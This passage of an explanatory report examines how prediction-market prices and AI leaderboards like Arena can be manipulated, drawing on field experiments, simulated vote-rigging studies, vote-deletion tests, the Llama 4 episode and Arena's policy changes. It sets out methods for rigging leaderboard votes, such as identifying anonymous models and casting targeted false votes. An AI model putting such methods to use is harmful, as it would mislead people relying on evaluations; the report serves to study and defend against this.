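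The recovery slowed over time, as Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts. The share of the price change undone after 60 days is close to the 40% in their simulation with 11 traders, though this may be a coincidence. With 31 traders, which is nearer the average number in the real markets, the simulated share was 67%.

### Which markets recovered faster

Rasooly and Rozzi also compared different kinds of market one week after the push, when the gap between the upward and downward groups averaged 7.5 points. For most characteristics, they split the markets at the median. Most markets had no trades in the 24 hours before the push, so for recent trading they compared markets that had some with markets that had none.

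| Characteristic | Gap in markets with it, or with more of it | Gap in markets without it, or with less | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.096 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the characteristic had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, only recent trading made a significant difference. With five independent comparisons, the chance of at least one meeting that standard by luck would be about 23%. All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, which is some reason to believe them. But markets that are busy by one measure tend to be busy by the others, so the five results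 are not separate pieces of evidence.

When a market's question also appeared on Metaculus, 47% of the push was reversed within a week, compared with 23% for other markets. Traders who can look up an independent forecast have less need to learn from the price and can more easily see when it is wrong. This may matter for AI, because Metaculus has forecasts on many AI questions. But only about 9% of the markets had a counterpart there, and those questions may differ in other ways, such as by being more carefully worded or attracting better-informed traders.

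Total volume was the worst predictor of how quickly a market recovers, at least in this simple comparison. Prices reversed 31% of the push in markets with above-median volume and 19% in those below the median, but the difference could be chance. In the quarter of markets with the most volume, prices reversed about 46%. High total volume means little if the traders behind it have all left, whereas trading in the last day shows that some traders are still active.

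Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, prices had moved only 37% of the way back a week after researchers shifted them.

### A smaller test with dollars

One objection to the first experiment is that people take less care over charity donations than over their own money. In September 2024, Manifold announced a second currency that users could exchange for US dollars at roughly one to one, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of the new markets between December 2024 and February 2025. There were too few suitable markets to leave a group untouched, so they moved the price up or down in every market. They moved prices by four points instead of five because an early version of their paper was circulating, and traders might have recognised a series of five-point moves.

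The trades cost $15.72 on average and $1,729 in total, and the most expensive cost $175. Before the researchers traded, the markets averaged about 14 traders and $176 in total trading volume, so the average trade equaled about 9% of that volume.

The gap between the groups began at 8 points and fell to 5.9 after one day, 5.2 after three and 4.6 after six. Manifold suspended trading in most of the dollar markets on 13 February 2025, the day Rasooly and Rozzi had planned to finish collecting prices. In the 89 markets with a seventh day of data, the gap was 3.5 points and still statistically significant.

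Prices therefore recovered by about 42% in six days, compared with 25% in a week in the main experiment. Traders may correct mistakes faster when dollars are at stake, but the dollar markets were also more active. Among markets with some trading in the 24 hours before the push, the recovery was 43% in the dollar markets and 51% in the play-money markets. The sample is too small to settle the question, since the true gap after six days could plausibly have been anything from about 2 to 7 points. Even so, the dollar results make it unlikely that the original result depended on play money.

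### Why the studies disagree

Rhode and Strumpf saw prices recover within a day, while Rasooly and Rozzi could still detect their pushes after two months. Some of this difference is statistical. If prices in Iowa varied as much from week to week as Manifold's did, Rhode and Strumpf's 11 attacks would have been too few to reveal a remaining effect smaller than about three points after a week. The attacks had moved the winner contract by only about 2.5 cents, and its price ordinarily varied by 3.8 cents within a day, so a small lasting effect could have gone unnoticed.

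That cannot be the whole explanation, because the average effect in Iowa fell to about zero within twelve hours, rather than just becoming uncertain. The markets were also very different. A presidential election has polls, constant news coverage and a thousand traders, some of whom check prices every day. On Manifold, the typical market had a few dozen participants at most and no trades on the previous day. When nobody is looking, a price stays where the last trade left it, even if people would think it wrong. Even in Iowa, the price of the vote-share contract barely moved for about nine hours after an attack on that contract alone, which Rhode and Strumpf attribute to low activity in that market.

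Inattention probably explains much of the slow recovery on Manifold, but not all of it, because about half of the push remained after a week even in markets with recent trading. That fits Rasooly and Rozzi's model, in which even attentive traders undo only part of a push.

Unlike Manifold's traders, Camerer's bettors also saw many similar races and probably agreed fairly well about what a horse's odds should be. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, such agreement makes a price hard to move. AGI forecasters have no comparable record to draw on, and their forecasts differ far more.

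The laboratory results seem to depend mainly on the manipulator's resources and motives. Prices stayed accurate when manipulators lost their own money and other traders knew which way they wanted to push. Deck and colleagues gave one manipulator a third of the money and no reason to save any of it. They also hid the true event from everyone else, so traders could not tell whether the manipulator wanted a high price or a low one. This contrast fits Hanson and Oprea's theory about predictable pushes, although the experiments also differed in several other ways.

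### What the field experiments leave out

The main Manifold experiment included only markets that would settle by the end of 2025, and the dollar experiment only those that would settle by the end of 2026, so neither tested a contract on whether AGI will arrive in the 2030s. Rasooly and Rozzi left out very long contracts because these are less typical of other platforms, but acknowledged that such contracts might be relatively easy to manipulate. That agrees with the argument that few traders will lock up money for years to correct a price, though none of these experiments tested it.

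They also excluded from the main experiment any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by five points, so all 556 pushes together cost at most about $1,100. This rule removed many markets with prices near 0% or 100%, which the platform's pricing formula makes expensive to move, and many AI contracts concern events that traders consider unlikely. The experiment also left out markets with fewer than ten traders, which may be the easiest to distort.

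The results provide little evidence about a contract like Polymarket's on OpenAI announcing AGI, which has about $9,000 in open offers. That contract has far more money behind it than any market in the main experiment, and its price does not come from a formula. A larger market might correct itself quickly, as Iowa's did, or slowly, as Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests.

Rasooly and Rozzi pushed each market once, by a fixed amount, and then left it alone. They think their results understate the danger, because a determined manipulator could return whenever the price fell back and vary the size of the purchases to avoid suspicion. Posting persuasive comments alongside the trades might also help. Larger pushes could backfire, since a price that suddenly looks absurd attracts people who want to bet against it. The experiment used only four- and five-point pushes, so it could not measure how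 far someone can move a contract before that happens.

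## How few votes can change an arena ranking

Voting on Arena is free, unlike trading to move a market price. Someone who wants to change Arena's ranking needs enough votes on the right models, and the number required depends on how the site turns votes into scores.

### How votes become scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the gap between two models' scores determines how often voters prefer one to the other. If model A has score R_A and model B has score R_B, then on Arena's scale

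chance that voters prefer A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Models with equal scores each win half the time. A 100-point lead implies a 64% win rate, and a 400-point lead implies about 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Only the gaps between scores affect the predicted win rates, so the site has to set one score to an arbitrary value. Chatbot Arena set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, to 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

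On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the top two scores, 1,539 and 1,528. By the formula, an 11-point lead means voters would prefer Carbon in 51.6% of direct comparisons. Distinguishing that rate from a tie at the usual 95% confidence level takes roughly 3,800 decisive votes between the two models. With 1,000 votes, the sampling error is about 22 points either way, twice the lead. If the true win rate is 51.6%, a sample of 3,800 votes would detect the difference only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 7,800.

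In mid-November Arena had 4,273 votes on Carbon and 20,779 on Argon. Arena's version of the table without ties shows 3,309 votes on Carbon. Because Carbon's votes were spread over all its opponents, the order of the two models depended heavily on indirect comparisons, such as how often each had beaten the same Claude models. Arena gave a margin of error of 10 points for Carbon and 5 for Argon, about what a simple calculation gives for those numbers of votes. It listed each model's possible rank as first to third.

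Those margins come from Arena's main table, which uses style control, an adjustment that removes the effect of answer length and formatting. On 22 November, Arena (2026) put Carbon's lead in that table at 7 points. The 11-point lead appears to come from the table without style control. Polymarket and Kalshi use that second table to settle their "best AI model" contracts, which pay out even when the leaders are statistically tied. DeFi Rate reports that Polymarket will compare unrounded scores if two models share a rank in December, so a fraction of a point could decide who gets paid.

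### What 11 points cost in votes

Suppose a model has 10,000 votes, split evenly between wins and losses, all against opponents with the same score as its own. If someone adds 327 wins, the ratio of wins to losses rises from 1 to 1.065. The model's score then rises by 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.065, or about 11 points, which matches Carbon's lead over Argon. Arena's total grew by about 50,000 votes between 18 and 22 November, so 327 votes is less than 3% of what the site collects in a day.

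The number of votes needed to change a model's score by a given amount is proportional to the number it already has. Argon had 20,779 votes, so raising its score by 11 points would have taken about 680 more. Carbon had only 4,273, so about 140 extra losses would have lowered its score by 11 points.

Most of what the example leaves out would make the attack harder. A leading model wins more than half its comparisons, and an expected win raises its score less. If the model had won 60% of its 10,000 votes, it would need about 390 more wins to gain 11 points. An attacker also has to wait for Arena to offer the right model and then recognise it without its name, and the site tries to filter out false votes. But the example also holds every other score fixed, and a false vote against a close rival would make the attack easier by lowering the rival's score.

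Genuine votes on Arena also dilute a push over time. If the model in the example received another 10,000 evenly split votes, the artificial 11 points would shrink to about 5.6. This happens even if nobody notices the push, whereas on Manifold a push faded only if traders bet against it. Dilution does little to help if the push comes just before a contract settles or a journalist looks up the ranking.

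### Simulated attacks

In January 2025, two research teams released studies that tested such attacks on copies of Chatbot Arena's past votes, not on the live site. Working with the site's developers, Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that a fairly simple program could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated an attacker who votes whenever the program detects that model, otherwise abstains, and is wrong 5% of the time. They recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 simulated comparisons.

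| Target model | Votes it already had | Change in rank | False votes needed | Comparisons the attacker had to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (test version) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14,514 | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |

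The paper summarises the effort required as roughly a thousand votes, but the last column is probably a better guide to it. The attacker had to request about 60 comparisons for every vote cast, because the target was usually not one of the two models shown. Limiting how many comparisons each person can request would make the attack much harder.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid most of that waste. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help the target. Suppose the target ranks just below model B. A false vote for model C over B lowers B's score and raises C's. If the target has often beaten C, its score also rises a little, because those wins now count as wins over a stronger opponent. An attacker who can recognise every model, not just the target, can therefore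 use almost every comparison.

Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, setting aside a tenth of them to stand in for other users voting during the attack. Hundreds of false votes were enough to improve a model's rank. This count includes every comparison the attacker votes on, so it should be compared with the last column of the table. They say that an attacker voting only on the target model would need more than 10,000 comparisons, counted the same way, to raise it one place. In one demonstration, rigging lifted Microsoft's Phi-3-small by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes lifted it by one.

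Phi-3-small and others in the main tests, such as Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 7B, are small models that ranked far from the top. Reaching first place may therefore take more than hundreds of votes.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. A model typically needed about 2,000 false votes, less than 2% of the total, to gain two or three places. With up to 10,000 false votes, some models rose 20 places, and every model below second place could gain at least one. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move than those further down, partly because they had more votes.

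The number of models with scores just above the target's mattered most. A small gain in points moves a model past many others if their scores are close together, as they are near the top of Arena's current ranking. In mid-November, 34 models were within 50 points of the leader, and only six points separated fourth place from eighth.

Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in line with the size of the dataset. Arena's text ranking now has more than nine million votes, and 2% of that is over 180,000, far more than a casual attacker could cast. That figure applies only if every model's vote count grows with the total. Carbon had 4,273 votes in mid-November, not many more than the average of about 3,600 per model in their much smaller dataset. Once an attacker is voting on a new leader on the full site, it may be nearly as easy to move as a model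 in that dataset. Finding it among more than 400 models would take longer, unless Arena shows new models more often.

### Moving a ranking with honest votes

An attacker can change a model's rank without casting insincere votes. In another of Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, voters always chose the answer that people had actually preferred, but they asked only the kinds of question on which the target model did unusually well, such as questions in a particular language. Some models moved after as few as 500 of these votes, and the largest gain, with up to 10,000 votes, was 15 places. Sorting questions by features such as creativity or mathematics instead gave gains of up to 14 places. Checks for dishonest voting would struggle to catch this, because each vote looks like a sincere opinion. A community of users with unusual interests could shift the ranking in the same way without meaning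 to.

Adding models can change the order of existing ones. If the target model beats some third model more often than its rivals do, entering copies of that third model can raise the target's rank. Ten copies usually raised a target by one to seven places, and in one case by 15. Combining extra models with chosen questions produced the largest gain in the study, 45 places. These simulations assume that the site would accept ten near-identical models, which it could easily refuse.

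Fleisig and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the similarity between the Bradley–Terry model and the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Kiribati has used the Borda count in some elections, where a political scientist documented tactical voting and the nomination of extra candidates. This is evidence that people exploit this kind of rule when the prize is large enough, though politicians in a small country know far more about their voters than an outsider knows about Arena's voters.

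### Deleting votes instead of adding them

Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how many real votes they would have to delete from a ranking before the leader changed. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the leader's advantage, deleted the votes that contributed most and recalculated the scores. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

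| Ranking | Who judged | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Site users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Site users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | Site users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
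| Search Arena (web search) | Site users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes decided the order of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The second-place version had lost one comparison to the model ranked 43rd and another to the model ranked 45th, and deleting those losses put it first. A surprising result affects a score more than an expected one, but two votes still cannot move a model with thousands of votes very far. The two versions must have been less than about a point apart, which is effectively a tie on Arena's scale.

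MT-bench, the most stable of the rankings, uses 80 questions that researchers wrote to separate strong models from weak ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that it is stable because of its careful questions and expert judges. Expert judges cannot be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly stable when AI models judged. MT-bench also compares only six models, and if the best two differ clearly in quality, reversing them requires deleting many votes, whoever the judges are. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

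Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to adding and reversing votes. In the same set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, their method changed the leader by deleting five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Adding votes seemed less effective in Vision Arena, where they found no way to change the leader with additions of up to 5% of the total, although reversing 25 votes was enough. Reversing a vote is the same as deleting it and adding its opposite, so their search may have missed additions that would work.

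They also found that, on average, it took about 13 times as many vote changes to put one model ahead of another by more than the margins of error as it did just to swap their ranks. In the Chatbot Arena data, adding two votes swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, and adding 26 put the lower one ahead by more than the margins of error. Readers who ignore gaps smaller than the margin of error are therefore harder to mislead, but 26 well-chosen votes is still very few.

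### Why fragility does not prove manipulation

A ranking can depend on two votes even if both were honest. Someone may have clicked the wrong button, or preferred a weak model's answer to one unusual request. Huang and colleagues used a newer AI model, GPT-5.1, to examine the two votes, and it rated them as different from what a typical user would prefer. But with tens of thousands of voters, some odd choices are certain. Similarly, deleting 17 games from the basketball data changes the top team, though nobody suspects those games were fixed.

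The deletion test also looks for the worst case with all the results already known. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues made changes at random instead, the order of the models barely changed. An attacker who adds votes can do less than the test assumes, because they cannot remove other people's votes or choose which two models will appear. Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend treating a fragile result as a reason to collect more votes or delay an update, not as evidence that the data are invalid.

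A stable ranking may also have been manipulated. An attacker who cast thousands of false votes for one model would give it such a large lead that deleting a few votes would not change first place.

Evidence of real attacks has to come from the live site. Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did the same in September. In a note printed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the site said that as of January 2025 it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its ranking, though it may have missed some. Fleisig and colleagues, writing almost two years later, also used only old data because they thought it unethical to interfere with a live ranking. Their study therefore does not show how many false votes would get past Arena's filters.

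An anonymous bettor has claimed online to have rigged Arena votes to win money on prediction markets. Arena disputed that a simple script could get past its defences. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without Arena's records of which votes it discarded.

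## What audits of live rankings found

A company can raise its rank on Arena by choosing which version of its model voters see, even if every vote is genuine. Meta's launch of Llama 4 and an outside audit of Arena's records, both in April 2025, showed how far companies could take this.

### Llama 4

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two downloadable models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, praised Maverick's performance for its cost and said "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on Arena. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The downloadable Maverick was a different version, which Arena had not yet ranked.

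Users began asking questions, and Arena responded within three days. It said in a statement, which Willison also posted, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked model was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, including the requests, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

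Arena then added the downloadable, unmodified version of Maverick. *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that by 11 April it ranked 32nd, below several older models. Arena decided to score only this version from then on and promised to change its rules.

The downloadable Maverick ranked fairly high on other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models the research organisation was tracking at the time of release, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Arena ranked a different set of models, so the model's positions on the two lists are not directly comparable. Still, much of the 30-place gap between the two versions of Maverick probably came from how they wrote.

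AI researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the ranking. A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, answered that the company tries "all types of custom variants" and that the ranked one, optimised for chat, "also performs well on LMArena". The quotations come from *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a report by The Verge. Meta had disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental version, but only in a few words of an announcement about a different one. Readers of the announcement could not download the experimental version, and outsiders can't tell whether Meta built it to rank highly.

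### The private variants

At the end of the same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader audit, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined several sets of records from January 2024 to April 2025, covering about 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. Most of the comparisons came from Arena's public data. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025, and had about 197,000 requests that Arena had sent to models made by Cohere, an AI company.

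Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They say they began the study because Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

The live comparisons included private variants, unreleased versions that companies test on Arena under anonymous labels. Singh and colleagues identified the makers by asking the models, and attributed a variant to a company if it consistently named that company. They counted 27 variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta appeared on Arena's separate ranking for questions about images, bringing Meta's total to 43. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

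These counts are approximate, since a model can be wrong about who made it. The three months also included Meta's preparations for Llama 4, so Meta may look more unusual than it was. Zhang reports in *LMArena*, a company profile, that the site had run more than 300 private tests and evaluated about 400 public models by April 2025.

Singh and colleagues called this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena, then named LMArena, rejected the charge in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. It added that large companies had more variants because they developed more models, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

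In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing rules did not make this clear, so a company could have been entitled to test ten variants without knowing it. The capacity condition also lets Arena decide whose tests run when it can't run them all.

### How luck raises the best of several scores

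A company that tests many variants and publishes only the one with the highest score tends to get a higher published score, even if the variants are all equally good. Each variant's score includes some luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked, so the variant with the highest score will tend to be a lucky one.

The size of the effect depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. If all the variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of two scores will on average be about 0.56 standard errors too high, the best of 10 about 1.5, and the best of 27 about 2. For a model that wins half its votes, the standard error is roughly 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

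| Equal variants tested | Expected excess in the best score, 1,000 votes each | Expected excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Going from 10 variants to 50 adds much less than going from one to 10, so a company gets most of the benefit from its first few attempts.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, to LMArena's live site twice under different labels. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not meaningfully different. With margins of about 21 points on each score, identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But Singh and colleagues argue that a company can publish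 the luckier score, and overlapping margins don't prevent that.

They also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done about equally well in Cohere's own tests. The two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version.

Companies can also benefit from luck in the public ranking by listing the same model more than once. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. They treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as each model's true quality, generated new votes, and recorded the best rank that any copy reached. One extra copy lifted some models by seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had about 30 votes or fewer.

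Hays and colleagues compare each copy to a lottery ticket. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of finishing first. If one company enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 models, and its chance rises to about 36%. An extra copy also changes the other models' scores, because they are now compared with it, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small once there are enough votes.

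### What fresh votes remove and what they leave

Arena's main defence is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. Those votes come from new users with new questions, so a model's luck in the private test doesn't affect them. LMArena estimated the gain from testing at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and said this gain shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate.

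How quickly the excess shrinks depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from the private test. Hays and colleagues say companies cannot benefit from luck in private testing as long as only fresh votes count towards the public ranking. If Arena keeps the old votes, they continue to raise the score. The best of 27 equally good variants, expected to be about 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, would still be nearly 8 points too high after another 2,000 and about 2 points too high after another 17,000.

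In 2025, LMArena planned to label a model's score "provisional" if its maker had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Near the top of the current ranking, a score 8 points too high could move a model up several places and decide a "best AI model" contract.

Fresh votes do not remove gains that come from real differences between variants. If voters prefer one variant because it is friendlier or uses more bullet points, new voters will probably prefer it too. Singh and colleagues' simulation seems to be mostly about this kind of gain. Their paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the detailed text. LMArena objected that the original version of the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

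The objection matters because the share of the gain due to luck depends on how much the variants' true scores differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that their measured scores have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes each, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points, which fresh votes would remove. If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of only 10 points, the best of 20 would look about 22 points better than average, and luck would account for about 6 of those points.

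Arena and its critics were measuring different things. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena reports simulating identical variants, whose scores can differ only by luck. It considers real differences between variants harmless, because part of a benchmark's job is to help companies find their best model. Arena also told The Decoder that it is good if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

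That is a reasonable answer if the company releases the variant that won and readers understand what the score measures. But voters' preferences are an imperfect guide to ability. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. He was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address companies' freedom to choose among dozens of variants, and he wanted a footnote for each leading model with the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores.

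Using Arena to choose which variant to release also makes companies harder to compare. Suppose one company tests 20 variants on Arena and releases the voters' favourite, while another chooses its release using its own maths and coding tests. The first company may rank higher on Arena even if its models are no better overall.

Llama 4 shows how large an error can remain however many votes are collected. More votes on the experimental version of Maverick would have made its score more precise, but the score still would not have measured the version people could download.

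### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Many rankings use a fixed set of test questions, so they have no new votes to correct a lucky choice. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied one of these, the Open LLM Leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nobody outside a company knows how many variants it tried, so Yang and Chen calculated how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being good evidence that its model was better.

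The chance of a lucky high score depends on how similar the variants are. Two nearly identical models get the same questions right and wrong, so testing the second adds little to that chance. Across the range of similarities that Yang and Chen considered, 27 related variants gave as much opportunity for a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent ones.

Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking, using answers to 28,659 questions. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to rule out chance, even if its maker had submitted only one model. The typical lead was less than a fifth of a standard error. Neighbours in a list of nearly 400 models are bound to be close, so the models at the top may still be better than those at the bottom.

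Of the three leads that passed the simple test, the first-placed model's lead would survive about 13 to 17 hidden variants under Yang and Chen's main assumptions, but not 27. The third-placed model's lead would fail with three. On a newer version of the ranking, one lead survived 27 variants under every adjustment they tried. Yang and Chen chose 27 because of Meta's tests on Arena. They had no evidence that anyone had tested hidden variants for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

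### Who receives the data

Companies also get data from Arena, because a company that runs its own model for the site receives every request that users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that the 83 models whose weights anyone can download had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models another 8.9%. Each request goes to two models, so different companies can hold some of the same data.

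LMArena replied that its official statistics put open models at 40.9%, and that the paper had left out downloadable models such as Llama. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues' two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google together received slightly more data than all 124 open models.

Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer that. Extra appearances bring in more requests, but they don't raise a score by themselves, since a model can lose comparisons as well as win them. Private variants also bring in more requests. When Cohere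 went from one variant to three, the share of requests it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena collects no new data on models it has retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones, a smaller gap than the paper's language about bias might suggest.

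Retiring models can also distort scores, because users' questions change. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from about 24% in April 2023 to about 44% by January 2025. A retired model that is good at Russian can't benefit from the change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. When they removed one model before the second kind became common, the final ranking of the four differed from the ranking when all of them stayed in.

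### Training on Arena's requests

To measure how much training on Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training. Arena data made up none of the training material for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's users, using an OpenAI model to judge the answers against those of a small Llama model.

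| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the paper's widely quoted 112% gain), while the MMLU scores fell slightly. The training therefore made the model much better at the kind of request people make on Arena without making it more knowledgeable.

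LMArena objected that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the experiment shows nothing about scores on Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard ranks models almost exactly as Arena's voters do, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation comes from ordinary models and may not hold for one trained on Arena data, because an AI judge might reward that model's learned habits more than people would. A small model also has more to learn from such training than a leading one, so the 112% gain is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google could achieve.

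Training on Arena data probably still helps somewhat on the live site, because users repeat requests. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The experiment also shows only what such training can do, not which companies have done it.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has since changed some of its rules. The 30 April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, openly allows every company to test multiple variants before release, within the system's limits. Each variant runs under its own anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes or the company withdraws it. Arena then gives the company the results privately. It also shares users' conversations with the company to help improve the model.

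If the company later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. This rule covers more models than the 2025 plan, which applied only to companies with more than ten parallel tests, but it requires "enough" votes instead of 2,000. Arena doesn't say in the policy whether votes from the private test still count afterwards.

Arena's rule for models listed shortly before their general release most directly addresses the Llama 4 episode. The company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. Under this rule, Meta could have listed its experimental Maverick before release only by making a false statement or by releasing that version.

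Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. Arena has clearly adopted one of them.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in April 2026 | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Companies may withdraw unreleased models, and their scores stay private | No |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire a model that is unavailable, has a newer version or has cheaper and better rivals | No |
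| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new models and leading ones | Partly |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list | Yes |

Arena forbids companies from withdrawing a model that is already public once testing has begun. For unreleased models, a company can still test 27 variants and show the public only one score. The new rules make it harder to advertise one model and release another, and they include a warning to readers that luck can affect early scores. Companies can still choose the variant that voters like most, which Arena regards as a service.

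### Who pays for Arena

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, with volunteers, academic funding and sponsors. It became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May, in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the university's own investment office, according to Zhang. It raised another $150 million in January 2026 and $200 million in October. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as leaders of the latest round, which valued the company at $3.1 billion.

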